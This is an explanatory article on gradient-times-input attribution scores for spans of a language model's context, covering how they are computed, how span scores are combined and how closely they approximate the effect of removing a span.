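# Gradient-times-input scores for spans of text in language models, and how well they match the effect of removing the span

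## What does it mean for a span of text to influence a model's answer?

Gradient-times-input is a method for estimating how much each part of a language model's input contributed to its output. People often give a model a lot of text along with a question, such as search results, a contract or the earlier turns of a conversation. The answer usually depends on some of that text and hardly at all on the rest. The direct way to test whether a part mattered is to remove it, run the model again and measure how much the probability of the answer changes, but this is slow to do for every part of a long input. Gradient-times-input scores all the parts at once, with one run of the model and one pass back through the same computation. The scores are approximate, and it is an open question when they rank the parts in the same order as removal would.

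A span is a contiguous piece of the input, such as a sentence, a paragraph or a retrieved document, that gets a single score. Some papers call spans "chunks" or "sources".

### From text to a single number

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token in the model's vocabulary has an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes these embeddings. The model holds one vector for each position in the text. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and a series of layers adds to it. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier positions, mixed in proportions called attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. A feedforward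 block then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next.

Measuring what an answer depended on requires a number that can change with the input. The usual choice is the probability that the model assigns, under different inputs, to the exact response it originally gave. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. The wording of the answer would be a poor measure because a model may phrase the same answer in many ways. The model generates no new text when scoring the original response. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the response so far, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean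 that the response is less likely. The same method works for one sentence of a longer response, with the earlier sentences held fixed.

The target function is the number being explained. From here on, it is the log-probability of a fixed response unless a study uses something else.

### The removal effect

With a target function in hand, influence has a simple definition. Take the log-probability of the response given the full context, and subtract its log-probability given the context without span $s$:

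$$\text{removal effect}(s) = \log p(\text{response} \mid \text{context}) - \log p(\text{response} \mid \text{context without } s)$$

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) use this definition in *AttriBoT* and call it leave-one-out. The value is positive if the span made the response more likely and negative if it made the response less likely. There are several ways to remove a span, such as deleting its tokens or replacing them with other text, and they can give different values.

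Suppose someone gives a model three sentences and asks when the Tarn Bridge opened, and the model answers, "It opened in 1931." The bridge and the numbers below are invented.

| Context | Log-probability of the response | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| All three sentences | −0.4 | |
| Without "The Tarn Bridge opened to traffic in 1931." | −5.2 | 4.8 |
| Without "It replaced a ferry that had run since 1874." | −0.9 | 0.5 |
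| Without "A local firm repainted it green last summer." | −0.3 | −0.1 |

These are natural logarithms, so an effect of 4.8 means that the response becomes about 120 times less likely, falling from a probability of 67% to roughly half a percent. Removing the ferry sentence lowers the probability from 67% to 41%. Removing the sentence about paint makes the response a little more likely.

Each of these values depends on what else is in the context. If the third sentence had been "Crowds attended the opening in 1931", the removal effect of the first sentence might have been only 0.2, because the model could still copy the year from the third. The removal effect measures what a span adds to the rest of the context and to what the model learned in training.

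In real contexts, most spans have very little effect on the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues called a sentence relevant if removing it changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of at least two. By that standard, only the first sentence about the bridge would be relevant. They found that in a news summarisation dataset and a question-answering dataset, often only a few sentences were relevant, even when the context contained many.

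### Influence is not support

Influencing an answer is different from supporting it, though readers who want to know where an answer came from often look for the passage that supports it. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call a source corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it caused the model to produce the statement. By contributive sources, they meant training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the distinction to text in the prompt. In their example, a model misreads a fact and writes something false. One particular sentence in the context led to the false statement, although nothing in the context supports it.

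A word can influence a model's output even when a careful reader sees no reason for it to matter. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) removed single words from a model's partly written chain of reasoning and looked at its prediction for the next word. In one case, removing the word "and" lowered the probability of the top prediction, "complete", from 14.4% to 8.5%. "Significant" stayed at 12.1% and became the top prediction. The paper then collected 150 words whose removal had changed the top prediction, although the model, when asked, had answered that removal would change nothing. Human annotators agreed that 87% of these words were superfluous to the reasoning. Because the words were preselected as irrelevant, this figure does not estimate the share of all influential words that are superfluous.

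The reverse case is also common. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a documentation passage that correctly states that a function exists in an older version of the Python library pandas. If the model learned the same fact in training, deleting the passage barely changes the answer, and the passage scores close to zero. Trinh and colleagues count this as a defect, because a system that discards low-scoring text could throw away evidence that a person needs to check the answer. Whether it is a defect depends on the purpose, since a score near zero is correct for someone who wants to know what would change the output.

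Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often a model answers from memory when the retrieved passages contain the answer. They replaced a number, typically a year, with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original number must have learned it in training. Across six models, this happened for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test. The rate depends on how implausible the false value is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the year moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still cited a passage.

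Abbas and colleagues also tried to use leave-one-out scores to tell whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passages. The scores reached only 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. They attribute this to redundancy, because removing one passage has little effect when a second passage or the model's memory can supply the same value, whichever source the model used. A large removal effect is therefore good evidence that the response depends on a span, but the model may also have used a span whose removal has little effect.

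*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) makes a related distinction between faithful explanations, which match how the model arrived at its output, and explanations that are merely plausible to a person. Agreement with removal tests faithfulness, so a ranking can pass the test and still look odd to a reader.

### Influence is not attention

Attention weights are a convenient candidate for measuring influence, because the model already computes them and they are the proportions in which each position draws on earlier ones. Bastings and Filippova object that an attention weight describes only one point in the computation. By the middle layers, the vector at each position already contains information from other positions, so a large weight on a position does not mean that the model is using the word originally there.

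A second problem is that some tokens receive a lot of attention without contributing much. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes attention sinks as tokens, such as the first one in the text, that draw very high attention but carry little information. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) explain that this can happen because a token's contribution to an attention block's output depends on the length of the vector that its attention weight multiplies, and on whether that vector points the same way as the output, as well as on the weight itself. They compared four importance measures by zeroing the vectors of the tokens that each measure ranked highest, or lowest, and recording how much worse the model became at predicting text. Raw attention did worst in all four models they tested. They excluded sink tokens from the comparison, so the first token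 alone cannot explain the gap.

Attention can still be useful for measuring influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored each sentence by summing the average attention its tokens received, then removed the top-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the response fell. On Llama-3-8B, this score did nearly as well as their own method, which fits a linear model to the results of many random removals. The attention score did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

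*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) compared attention scores with the effect of replacing single tokens and found that the match depends heavily on how the weights are combined across layers. Two standard methods, attention rollout and attention flow, add up all the routes by which information could travel from a token to the answer. Early tokens have far more of these routes, so the scores mostly reflect position. In the three Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens in exact order from first to last in 383 of 384 prompts. A score based only on the strongest single route matched the replacement effects much better, with a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). The prompts were short and every answer was a single token. Even so, attention patterns evidently contain information about influence, although the amount of attention a span receives is an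 unreliable measure of it.

### Why use a gradient?

The removal effect is easy to define but slow to compute. Measuring it for $N$ spans takes $N+1$ forward passes (runs of the model over an input), one with the full context and one for each span removed. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the context is 98 sentences long, so exact removal would take 99 passes to explain one statement.

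A gradient offers a way around this. Imagine taking one number in one token's embedding and nudging it slightly upward. The target function moves a little in response, and the ratio of the two changes is the slope of the target function with respect to that number. The gradient at a token is the list of these slopes, one for each number in its embedding. If the embedding is $x$ and the gradient there is $g$, then a small change $\delta$ to the embedding changes the target function $F$ by approximately the dot product of the two:

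$$F(x + \delta) - F(x) \approx g \cdot \delta$$

For example, if an embedding has two entries, $(0.5, -0.2)$, and the gradient is $(3, 1)$, then raising the first entry by 0.01 raises the log-probability of the response by about 0.03.

Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes the gradient without anyone having to carry out the nudges. It works backward from the target function through the layers and gives the exact gradient for every token in one pass. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, note that this takes only a constant factor more computation than evaluating the model once, however many tokens there are. One forward and one backward pass therefore give a slope for every token in the 98 sentences.

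A slope measures how strongly the output would respond if a token's embedding changed, which is different from how much the token actually present contributed to the output. Bastings and Filippova call the first sensitivity and the second saliency. The gradient norm, which is the length of the gradient, measures sensitivity and ignores the embedding's own value. Gradient-times-input is meant to measure saliency by taking the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. In the two-entry example, the gradient norm is about 3.2 and the gradient-times-input score is $3 \times 0.5 + 1 \times (-0.2) = 1.3$. Many published tests concern the gradient norm, and their results do not necessarily apply to gradient-times-input.

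Removing a sentence is a large change to the input, but the gradient only describes how the target function behaves near the actual input. The slope may change between there and an input without the sentence. Liaw and colleagues warn that gradient-based scores can be wrong when spans interact, or when the local slope understates the effect of deletion.

In their own small experiment, the slope did agree with the effect of deletion. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct twelve short paragraphs of made-up local news and asked what colour a certain ceramic coating turns when heated. Only the seventh paragraph had the answer. They kept the model's completion fixed ("turns blue") and deleted each paragraph in turn. Deleting the seventh produced the largest fall in log-probability, and that paragraph also had the steepest slope. This slope, a close relative of gradient-times-input, was the derivative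 with respect to a parameter that gradually hides a paragraph from the attention blocks.

Finding one relevant paragraph among eleven irrelevant ones is about the easiest version of the task. It is harder when several spans matter by different amounts, when spans repeat each other, or when the context runs to many pages. Most uses don't need scores that exactly match the size of each span's effect, since a person who can check only three passages mainly wants the right three at the top of the list. We therefore need to know under what conditions gradient-times-input scores rank the spans in the same order as removing them one by one would.

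## How is the gradient-times-input score of a span computed?

The calculation requires access to the model's weights, because backpropagation has to run through every layer. A service that returns only text is not enough. With the weights at hand, there are seven steps:

1. Fix the response. Take the answer that the model gave, append its tokens to the prompt, and leave them unchanged from here on.
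2. Divide the context into spans, and record which tokens belong to each.
3. Look up the embedding $x_i$ of every token $i$, and run the model forward from the embeddings. A model normally starts from token numbers, but nobody can nudge token number 4,017 upward by 0.01. An embedding can change by small amounts.
4. Compute the target function $F$, here the log-probability of the response.
5. Backpropagate $F$ to the embeddings, which gives a gradient $g_i$ for each token. The weights stay as they are, so they need no gradients.
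6. Take the dot product of gradient and embedding at each token.
7. Add up the results over the tokens of each span.

For a span $A$, the last two steps are

$$s_i = g_i \cdot x_i, \qquad S(A) = \sum_{i \in A} s_i$$

The score uses the same sign convention as a removal effect. Training software usually reports a loss, which is the negative of the average log-probability, so backpropagating the loss without changing its sign reverses the ranking.

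Backpropagation stores the intermediate vectors for every position in every layer, which takes a lot of memory when the context is long. Yang, Alrabah and colleagues (2026), in *GBC*, save some of this memory by first running the fixed instructions at the start of the input without storing anything for gradients, then running the rest with gradients on. The scores of the later tokens stay exact because each position draws only on earlier ones, so later text can't affect the vectors of the instructions. This saves memory only if the text that needs no score comes first.

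### Choosing the target function

Log-probability is one of several targets in use. Ferrando and colleagues name logits and probabilities as the common choices. A logit is the raw number that the model gives to each token in its vocabulary before a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. If $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, then

$$\log p_w = z_w - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}, \qquad \nabla \log p_w = \nabla z_w - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v$$

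In the second equation, the log-probability score of a span is its logit score for the chosen token minus the probability-weighted average of its logit scores for all tokens. A span that raises every logit by the same amount changes no probabilities, so its log-probability score is zero, but its logit score is high.

Suppose only two continuations are possible, "1931" with probability 0.9 and "1932" with probability 0.1, and a span has a logit score of 2.0 for the first and 1.0 for the second. The span's log-probability score for "1931" is then 2.0 − (0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.0) = 0.1. This score is small because "1931" already has a high probability, so its log-probability can rise only slightly.

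A third choice is the difference between two logits. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it suits questions about why the model preferred one word to another. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the formula for a contrastive gradient-times-input score, which it credits to Yin and Neubig, and applies it to the choice between "has" and "have". Context words that only make some verb likely raise both logits, so their effects largely cancel out, leaving the effects of words that favour the singular or the plural. In the two-year example, the difference score is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, which does not shrink as the model becomes confident.

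Jin and colleagues used both kinds of target when they measured the effects of replacing tokens. For their artificial tasks, where the answer was a single letter, they used the logit of the answer minus the logit of a letter that was never a candidate answer in the prompt. For questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, they used the log-probability of the answer.

The last option is the plain probability of the response. Its gradient is $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$, so every score for a given response is the log-probability score multiplied by the same positive number, and the ranking of the spans is identical. The ranking by removal effect doesn't change either, because the removal that lowers the probability most also lowers the log-probability most. The choice between probability and log-probability matters when comparing scores across responses, or when the response is long. A response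 of 200 tokens with probability 0.5 each has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

Little research has tested the choice between logits and probabilities. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), a study of text classifiers, gives a reason to use probabilities: they contain information about how a class compares with the others. Its authors knew of no measurement of the choice's effect.

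### Responses of many tokens

One backward pass is enough for a response of any length, because the gradient of a sum of log-probabilities is the sum of their gradients. Summing only the log-probabilities of the year's tokens in "It opened in 1931" gives scores that explain only the year.

The tokens of a fixed response contribute unequally to a span's score, because earlier tokens can largely determine later ones. If an answer names the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, "Brunel" is nearly certain after "Isambard Kingdom", whatever the documents contain, so most of the name's contribution comes from its first token. The same is true of the removal effect, which uses the same fixed response.

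Some methods score each response token separately. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a table with the influence of every earlier token on every generated token. It scores the influence of one sentence on another by averaging the entries for every pair of tokens from the two sentences. Adding up signed gradient-times-input scores across the response tokens would give exactly the result of the single backward pass, but adding up gradient norms would not. If a context token has gradient (0.3, 0) for one response token and (−0.3, 0) for another, the single pass adds the gradients and gives a norm of 0, while separate passes give two norms of 0.3.

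### From words to sentences

Bastings and Filippova credit gradient-times-input to *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014). Denil and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a design older than the transformer, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They then used it to score the sentences in a review and pick out those that mattered most. The network first turned the word embeddings of each sentence into a sentence embedding. It then turned the sentence embeddings into a vector for the whole review, from which it predicted the label.

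To score a review, they ran the network forward, flipped the predicted label, and computed the loss as if the flipped label were correct. They then backpropagated this loss. Each word has an indicator, equal to 1 if the word is present, that selects its embedding from the vocabulary table. The slope of the loss with respect to this indicator is the dot product of the embedding and the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding. They used the absolute value of this slope as the word's importance.

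They scored each sentence directly, rather than combining word scores, by taking the dot product of the sentence's embedding inside the network and the gradient that reached it. To test the ranking, they trained a separate, simpler classifier on full reviews and then gave it only the top-ranked sentences. Its accuracy was 83.0% on full reviews, 82.8% when it saw at most a fifth of the sentences, and 73.2% with randomly chosen sentences. The selected sentences were evidently enough to classify a review, but the test did not measure how much the original network's output would have changed without them.

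A transformer has no embedding for a sentence at its input, so the token scores have to be combined somehow. The closest equivalent to the approach of Denil and colleagues is to multiply all the embeddings in a span by one shared number $\alpha$, which is 1 for the actual input, and take the slope with respect to it:

$$\left.\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\right|_{\alpha=1} = \sum_{i \in A} g_i \cdot x_i$$

This is the signed sum from step 7. It treats the span as a single unit, which matches an experiment that removes all its tokens together.

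### How the combining rule changes the ranking

Other rules are also used, and they can rank two spans in the opposite order. In this small example, each token's embedding has two entries. Span 1 has three tokens and span 2 has two.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient-times-input score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span 1, first | (1, 2) | (0.3, 0.05) | 0.4 |
| Span 1, second | (2, −1) | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.3 |
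| Span 1, third | (1, 1) | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.1 |
| Span 2, first | (1, 0) | (0.15, 0.4) | 0.15 |
| Span 2, second | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.15) | 0.15 |

The gradient norm of a span below is the square root of the sum of all its squared gradient entries.

| Rule | Span 1 | Span 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum of token scores | 0.2 | 0.3 | Span 2 |
| Sum of absolute token scores | 0.8 | 0.3 | Span 1 |
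| Signed mean of token scores | 0.07 | 0.15 | Span 2 |
| Largest token score | 0.4 | 0.15 | Span 1 |
| Gradient norm | 0.40 | 0.67 | Span 2 |

In the signed sum, token scores of opposite sign cancel. In span 1, the second token's score offsets most of the first's. This could happen in a sentence such as "The bridge opened in 1931, not in 1930 as planned", where one year supports the answer and the other competes with it. Cancellation is appropriate for predicting the effect of removing the whole sentence, because both years are removed together. Absolute values count the two effects as if they reinforced each other. They are more useful for finding passages that contain influential words, whether those words support the answer or compete with it.

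The gradient norm also puts span 2 first, but for a different reason. The first token of span 2 has the embedding (1, 0) and the gradient (0.15, 0.4). Most of the gradient lies along the second entry, where the embedding is zero, so that part adds to the norm but not to the gradient-times-input score. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that because a norm is never negative, it cannot separate words that support a prediction from words that oppose it, whereas gradient-times-input can. The paper adds that explanations from the two methods may contradict each other.

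The rules also differ in how they treat long spans. Suppose a paragraph of 100 tokens and a phrase of four tokens are both irrelevant, and every token has a score of 0.1 or −0.1 at random. The sum of absolute values is 10 for the paragraph and 0.4 for the phrase, so the paragraph scores 25 times as high only because it is longer. The signed sum grows more slowly because positive and negative scores partly cancel. Its typical size is about 1 for the paragraph and 0.2 for the phrase, a ratio of five. The gradient norm of a span also grows at this slower rate if its tokens' gradients have similar norms, but summing the tokens' separate norms gives a ratio of 25 again.

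Taking the mean removes this advantage but dilutes the score of a span in which only one token matters. A 40-token sentence in which one token scores 2.0 and the others score zero has a mean of 0.05. It ranks below a four-token heading with 0.1 at each token, which has a mean of 0.1, although the sentence's signed sum is 2.0 and the heading's is 0.4. Removing a span removes every token in it, so dividing by length is hard to justify when the goal is to predict the effect of removal. If all the spans have the same number of tokens, the sum and the mean rank them the same way. Using the largest token score avoids the dilution, but it ignores the rest of the span, and a long span is more likely to contain one high score by chance.

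The signed sum is also convenient because a paragraph's score equals the sum of its sentences' scores, wherever the boundaries fall. Removal effects need not add up in this way, but they nearly did in one test in *AttriBoT*, where the effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the summed effects of removing its sentences.

### What recent papers compute

Several recent papers that score spans by "gradients" used a norm of the gradient. *AttriBoT* (Liu and colleagues) took a single norm of the gradient of the response's likelihood over all the tokens of a source, as in the last row of the table above. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) summed the absolute gradient entries at each token (the l1 norm) and added these sums over the text, which gives 0.85 for span 1 and 1.20 for span 2 in the example. Both papers found that their gradient score did worse than methods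 based on removing text, but neither result is a test of gradient-times-input.

Yang and colleagues included gradient-times-input in their study of systems in which several language models pass messages to one another. To trace errors to their origin, they treated each incoming message as a span and scored it using gradients of the product of the response's token probabilities. They tried four scoring rules, taking either the mean or the maximum over tokens of either the l1 gradient norm or the gradient-times-input score. A language model then used the traces to rewrite the prompts, and the researchers tested how well the system tracked what users wanted in 100 dialogues on topics such as hotels and trains.

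| Rule | Qwen-3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gradient norm | 54.4% | 28.6% |
| Maximum gradient norm | 53.0% | 36.7% |
| Mean gradient-times-input | 51.9% | 39.0% |
| Maximum gradient-times-input | 51.0% | 38.9% |

The figures are the share of turns in which the system got every detail of the request right. The gradient norm did better with one model and gradient-times-input with the other, so the experiment does not show that either method is better. The test is also indirect, because the result depends on how well a language model rewrites prompts.

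Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, define a family of three gradient norms for single tokens. Let $y$ be the vector that the model produces at the last position, just before it computes the logits. The Jacobian $J_t$ is the table of slopes of every entry of $y$ with respect to every entry of the embedding of token $t$. Computing the full table would take one backward pass for each entry of $y$, which can mean thousands. Instead, they choose a direction $v$ and compute only the slopes along it, which takes a single pass for all tokens:

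$$\text{influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2$$

Up to a scale factor, this is the largest change along $v$ that a small nudge of a given length to the token's embedding could produce. The three scores differ in the choice of $v$:

- **Semantic Scope** uses the vector that turns $y$ into the logit of a chosen token. The score is then the ordinary gradient norm with that logit as target.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the whole set of next-token probabilities the most. This direction is the leading eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix, $W^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W$, where $W$ is the matrix that turns $y$ into logits and $p$ is the list of probabilities.
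- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of $y$ itself, so the target is the length of $y$. A longer $y$ in the same direction stretches all the logits and makes the model more confident.

Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope don't require choosing a response token, which is useful when many continuations would be equally good. None of the three methods multiplies the gradient by the input embedding, so they all measure sensitivity.

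The same paper compares its scores with a baseline called "Input × Gradient", which also differs from the dot product. The baseline multiplies the embedding and the gradient entry by entry and then takes the length of the result, whereas gradient-times-input adds up the entries. The second and third tokens of span 1 have gradient-times-input scores of −0.3 and 0.1, but the baseline's formula gives both 0.22. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) also uses the name "InputXGradient" for two versions, one that averages the products over the entries of the embedding and one that takes their length. The average is the dot product divided by a constant, so it ranks tokens in the same order. The length is never negative, so it loses the sign of the dot product.

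The gradient norm and gradient-times-input behave differently in practice. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) reports both as estimates of token influence for 16 models on 100 documents. The rank correlation between one model's scores and the consensus of the others was 0.77 for the gradient norm and 0.66 for gradient-times-input. These correlations measure agreement between models, not accuracy. Multiplying by the embedding adds variation between models, which could be noise or a real difference in which words each model relies on.

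## What does the score approximate about removing a span?

A span's gradient-times-input score is the slope of the model's output with respect to $\alpha$, the factor that multiplies all of the span's embeddings. The model receives the actual input when $\alpha = 1$, and lowering $\alpha$ to 0 removes the span by replacing its embeddings with zeros, which is called blank-out. The score and the blank-out effect therefore both describe the curve of the output as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1.

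### The slope at one end of a curve

Let $\varphi(\alpha)$ be the value of the target function when every embedding $x_i$ in span $A$ becomes $\alpha x_i$ and the rest of the input stays as it is. Then

$$S(A) = \varphi'(1), \qquad \text{blank-out effect}(A) = \varphi(1) - \varphi(0) = \int_0^1 \varphi'(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average slope between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write the effect of zeroing a single input in this form in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Gradient-times-input replaces the average slope with the slope at $\alpha = 1$, where the span is fully present.

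If the curve is a straight line, the score equals the effect of blanking out the span. If a sentence has the curve $\varphi(\alpha) = 3\alpha - \alpha^2$, blanking it out lowers the target by 2, but the score, which is the slope at $\alpha = 1$, is only 1 because the slope falls from 3 as $\alpha$ increases. With $\varphi(\alpha) = \alpha^2$, the score is 2 but blanking out the sentence lowers the target by only 1. The score is too small when the curve flattens towards the actual input and too large when it steepens.

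### What the estimate leaves out

A Taylor expansion gives the value of a function at one point from its derivatives at another. Expanding $\varphi(0)$ around $\alpha = 1$ and rearranging gives

$$\text{blank-out effect}(A) = S(A) - \tfrac{1}{2}\varphi''(1) + \tfrac{1}{6}\varphi'''(1) - \dots$$

Gradient-times-input keeps the first term and drops the rest. For the curve $3\alpha - \alpha^2$, the second derivative is −2, so the second term adds the missing 1. In terms of the embeddings, the second derivative is

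$$\varphi''(1) = \sum_{i \in A} \sum_{j \in A} x_i^\top H_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $H_{ij}$ is the table of second derivatives of $F$ with respect to the embeddings of tokens $i$ and $j$. The terms with $i = j$ measure how the target curves along each token's own embedding. The others measure interactions between tokens of the same span, such as the effect of "not" on what "in 1930" contributes.

The usual reason for dropping higher-order terms is that the step is small, so its square is much smaller. *DataDignity* (2026) relies on this. To find documents that an answer may have come from, it estimates how the log-probability of the fixed answer would change if a document's vector were mixed into the model's hidden states. The mixing weight is the size of the step, and the paper calls the estimate accurate when the weight is small enough that higher-order terms do not dominate the ranking. Removing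 a span fixes the step, from 1 to 0, at length 1, so its square is no smaller and this reason for dropping higher-order terms does not apply.

A model's output can change almost linearly even when its input changes a lot. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) estimates a model's output for a prompt with one set of worked examples from its output and gradient for a prompt with another set. It reports that this first-order estimate was accurate in models of up to 34 billion parameters. However, zeroing a paragraph changes the form of the prompt, unlike exchanging worked examples, so the higher-order terms could be larger for removal.

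### Where the estimate is exact

Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient-times-input and blank-out give identical scores when the model is linear in its inputs. If $F = \sum_i w_i x_i + c$, the gradient for input $i$ is $w_i$, so the score is $w_i x_i$. Setting $x_i$ to zero lowers $F$ by the same amount.

Two investments that grow to a total of $1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2$ after ten years illustrate the linear case. Someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradient is larger for the second investment, so an extra dollar would grow more there. The gradient-times-input scores are $105,000 for the first and $10,000 for the second. Each score equals the amount by which the total would fall without that investment.

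In a linear model, the scores of any set of inputs also add up to the effect of removing the set. Ancona and colleagues show that only linear behaviour guarantees this for sets of every size. They tested how closely it held in a small network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The network had a single hidden layer between the word embeddings and the output. For each review, they drew 100 random sets of words of a given size, zeroed each set, and correlated the change in output with the sum of the words' scores. The correlation was at its maximum for almost all set sizes, both for gradient-times-input and for the other methods, so each word contributed nearly independently to the network's output. This result does not carry over to transformers, because they are built to combine words.

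The score for a single span is exact if the output changes linearly with that span's scale factor, even if the model as a whole is not linear. For example, let $a$ and $b$ be the scale factors of two spans, and let $F = ab$. This could describe a question that needs two facts, such as "the bridge opened in the same year as the station" and the year the station opened. At $a = b = 1$, each span has a score of 1 and a blank-out effect of 1, even though neither contributes anything without the other. The scores sum to 2, but removing both spans lowers $F$ by only 1.

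### Expanding around the input or around the baseline

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, describe fourteen scoring methods by the Taylor terms that each one keeps. A term with only one input in it is an independent effect, and a term with several is an interaction effect. In their example, a network scores how much a scene looks like a study room:

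$$f = 3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$$

Each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. When all three are present, removing the book sets both terms to 0 and lowers $f$ by 5.

Gradient-times-input gives the book a score of 5, because the slope with respect to the book is $3 + 2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}$ and the desk and lamp are both there. The theorems of Deng and colleagues seem to imply a score of 3, because they say that gradient-times-input keeps only the first-order term of an input, while removal keeps every term that contains the input. The two scores differ because Deng and colleagues expand around the baseline when they analyze removal, but around the actual input in their proof for gradient-times-input, and the first-order terms of the two expansions are different quantities.

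*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, expands around the actual input for both. The effect of zeroing one input then equals its first-order term plus its own higher-order terms, with no interactions. The effect of zeroing a patch of inputs also includes the interactions among them. This agrees with the formula for $\varphi''(1)$ above, which has no terms for tokens outside the span. Other spans still affect the result because the slope and curvature at the actual input depend on them.

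Another equally valid comparison expands both methods around a zero baseline. In a polynomial term such as $a^k b$, the span's scale factor $a$ appears $k$ times. Differentiating with respect to $a$ and multiplying by $a$ gives $k a^k b$, so gradient-times-input counts the term $k$ times, while blank-out counts it once. The two methods therefore agree about $ab$ but disagree about terms such as $a^2$ or $a^3 b$.

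Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a more general result about methods with three properties: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline, an input feature that never affects the output scores zero, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. The scores from any such method equal the gradient multiplied by the difference between input and baseline, plus a remainder that comes from the second derivatives. The first term is gradient-times-input when the baseline is zero and the gradient is taken at the actual input.

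They also bound the size of the remainder by $L d M / 2$ for inputs between 0 and 1, where $M$ is the largest curvature of the model, $d$ is the number of inputs, and $L$ limits how much the method's scores can change when the model changes. A prompt of 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers per embedding has a $d$ of about four million, so the bound is useful only if the curvature is very small. The result also doesn't cover removal effects, because they usually don't add up to the total. In the example $F = ab$, they add up to 2, but the total is 1.

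### A correct ranking requires less than correct sizes

Scores can be wrong by a large factor and still put the spans in the right order. Suppose that each span contributes a fixed positive amount $w_k$ to a total, and the target is an increasing function $g$ of that total:

$$F = g(z), \qquad z = \sum_k w_k a_k + c$$

With all the scale factors at 1, the gradient-times-input score of span $k$ is $g'(z)\, w_k$. Since $g'(z)$ is the same for every span, the scores rank the spans by $w_k$. The blank-out effect, $g(z) - g(z - w_k)$, also grows with $w_k$, so the two rankings are identical however flat $g$ is at the actual input.

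For example, let $F = \log\sigma(5a + 3b + c - 2)$, where the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

| Span | Gradient-times-input score | Blank-out effect | Effect divided by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.0046 | 0.1260 | 28 |
| $b$ | 0.0027 | 0.0172 | 6.3 |
| $c$ | 0.0009 | 0.0016 | 1.7 |

The score for $a$ is 28 times too small, but the order is still right. The same form occurs when only two continuations are possible, because the log-probability of one is then exactly $\log\sigma$ of the difference between their logits. A confident model then has very small gradients, but its confidence alone cannot reorder spans that contribute separately to the logit difference. With more than two continuations, the log-probability depends on several differences, and the order is no longer guaranteed.

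If some weights are negative, the signed rankings still agree, but rankings by absolute value may not. The argument also fails if the slope is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although setting the input to zero would lower the output by 1. If several spans affected the output only through such a function, they would all score zero where it is flat.

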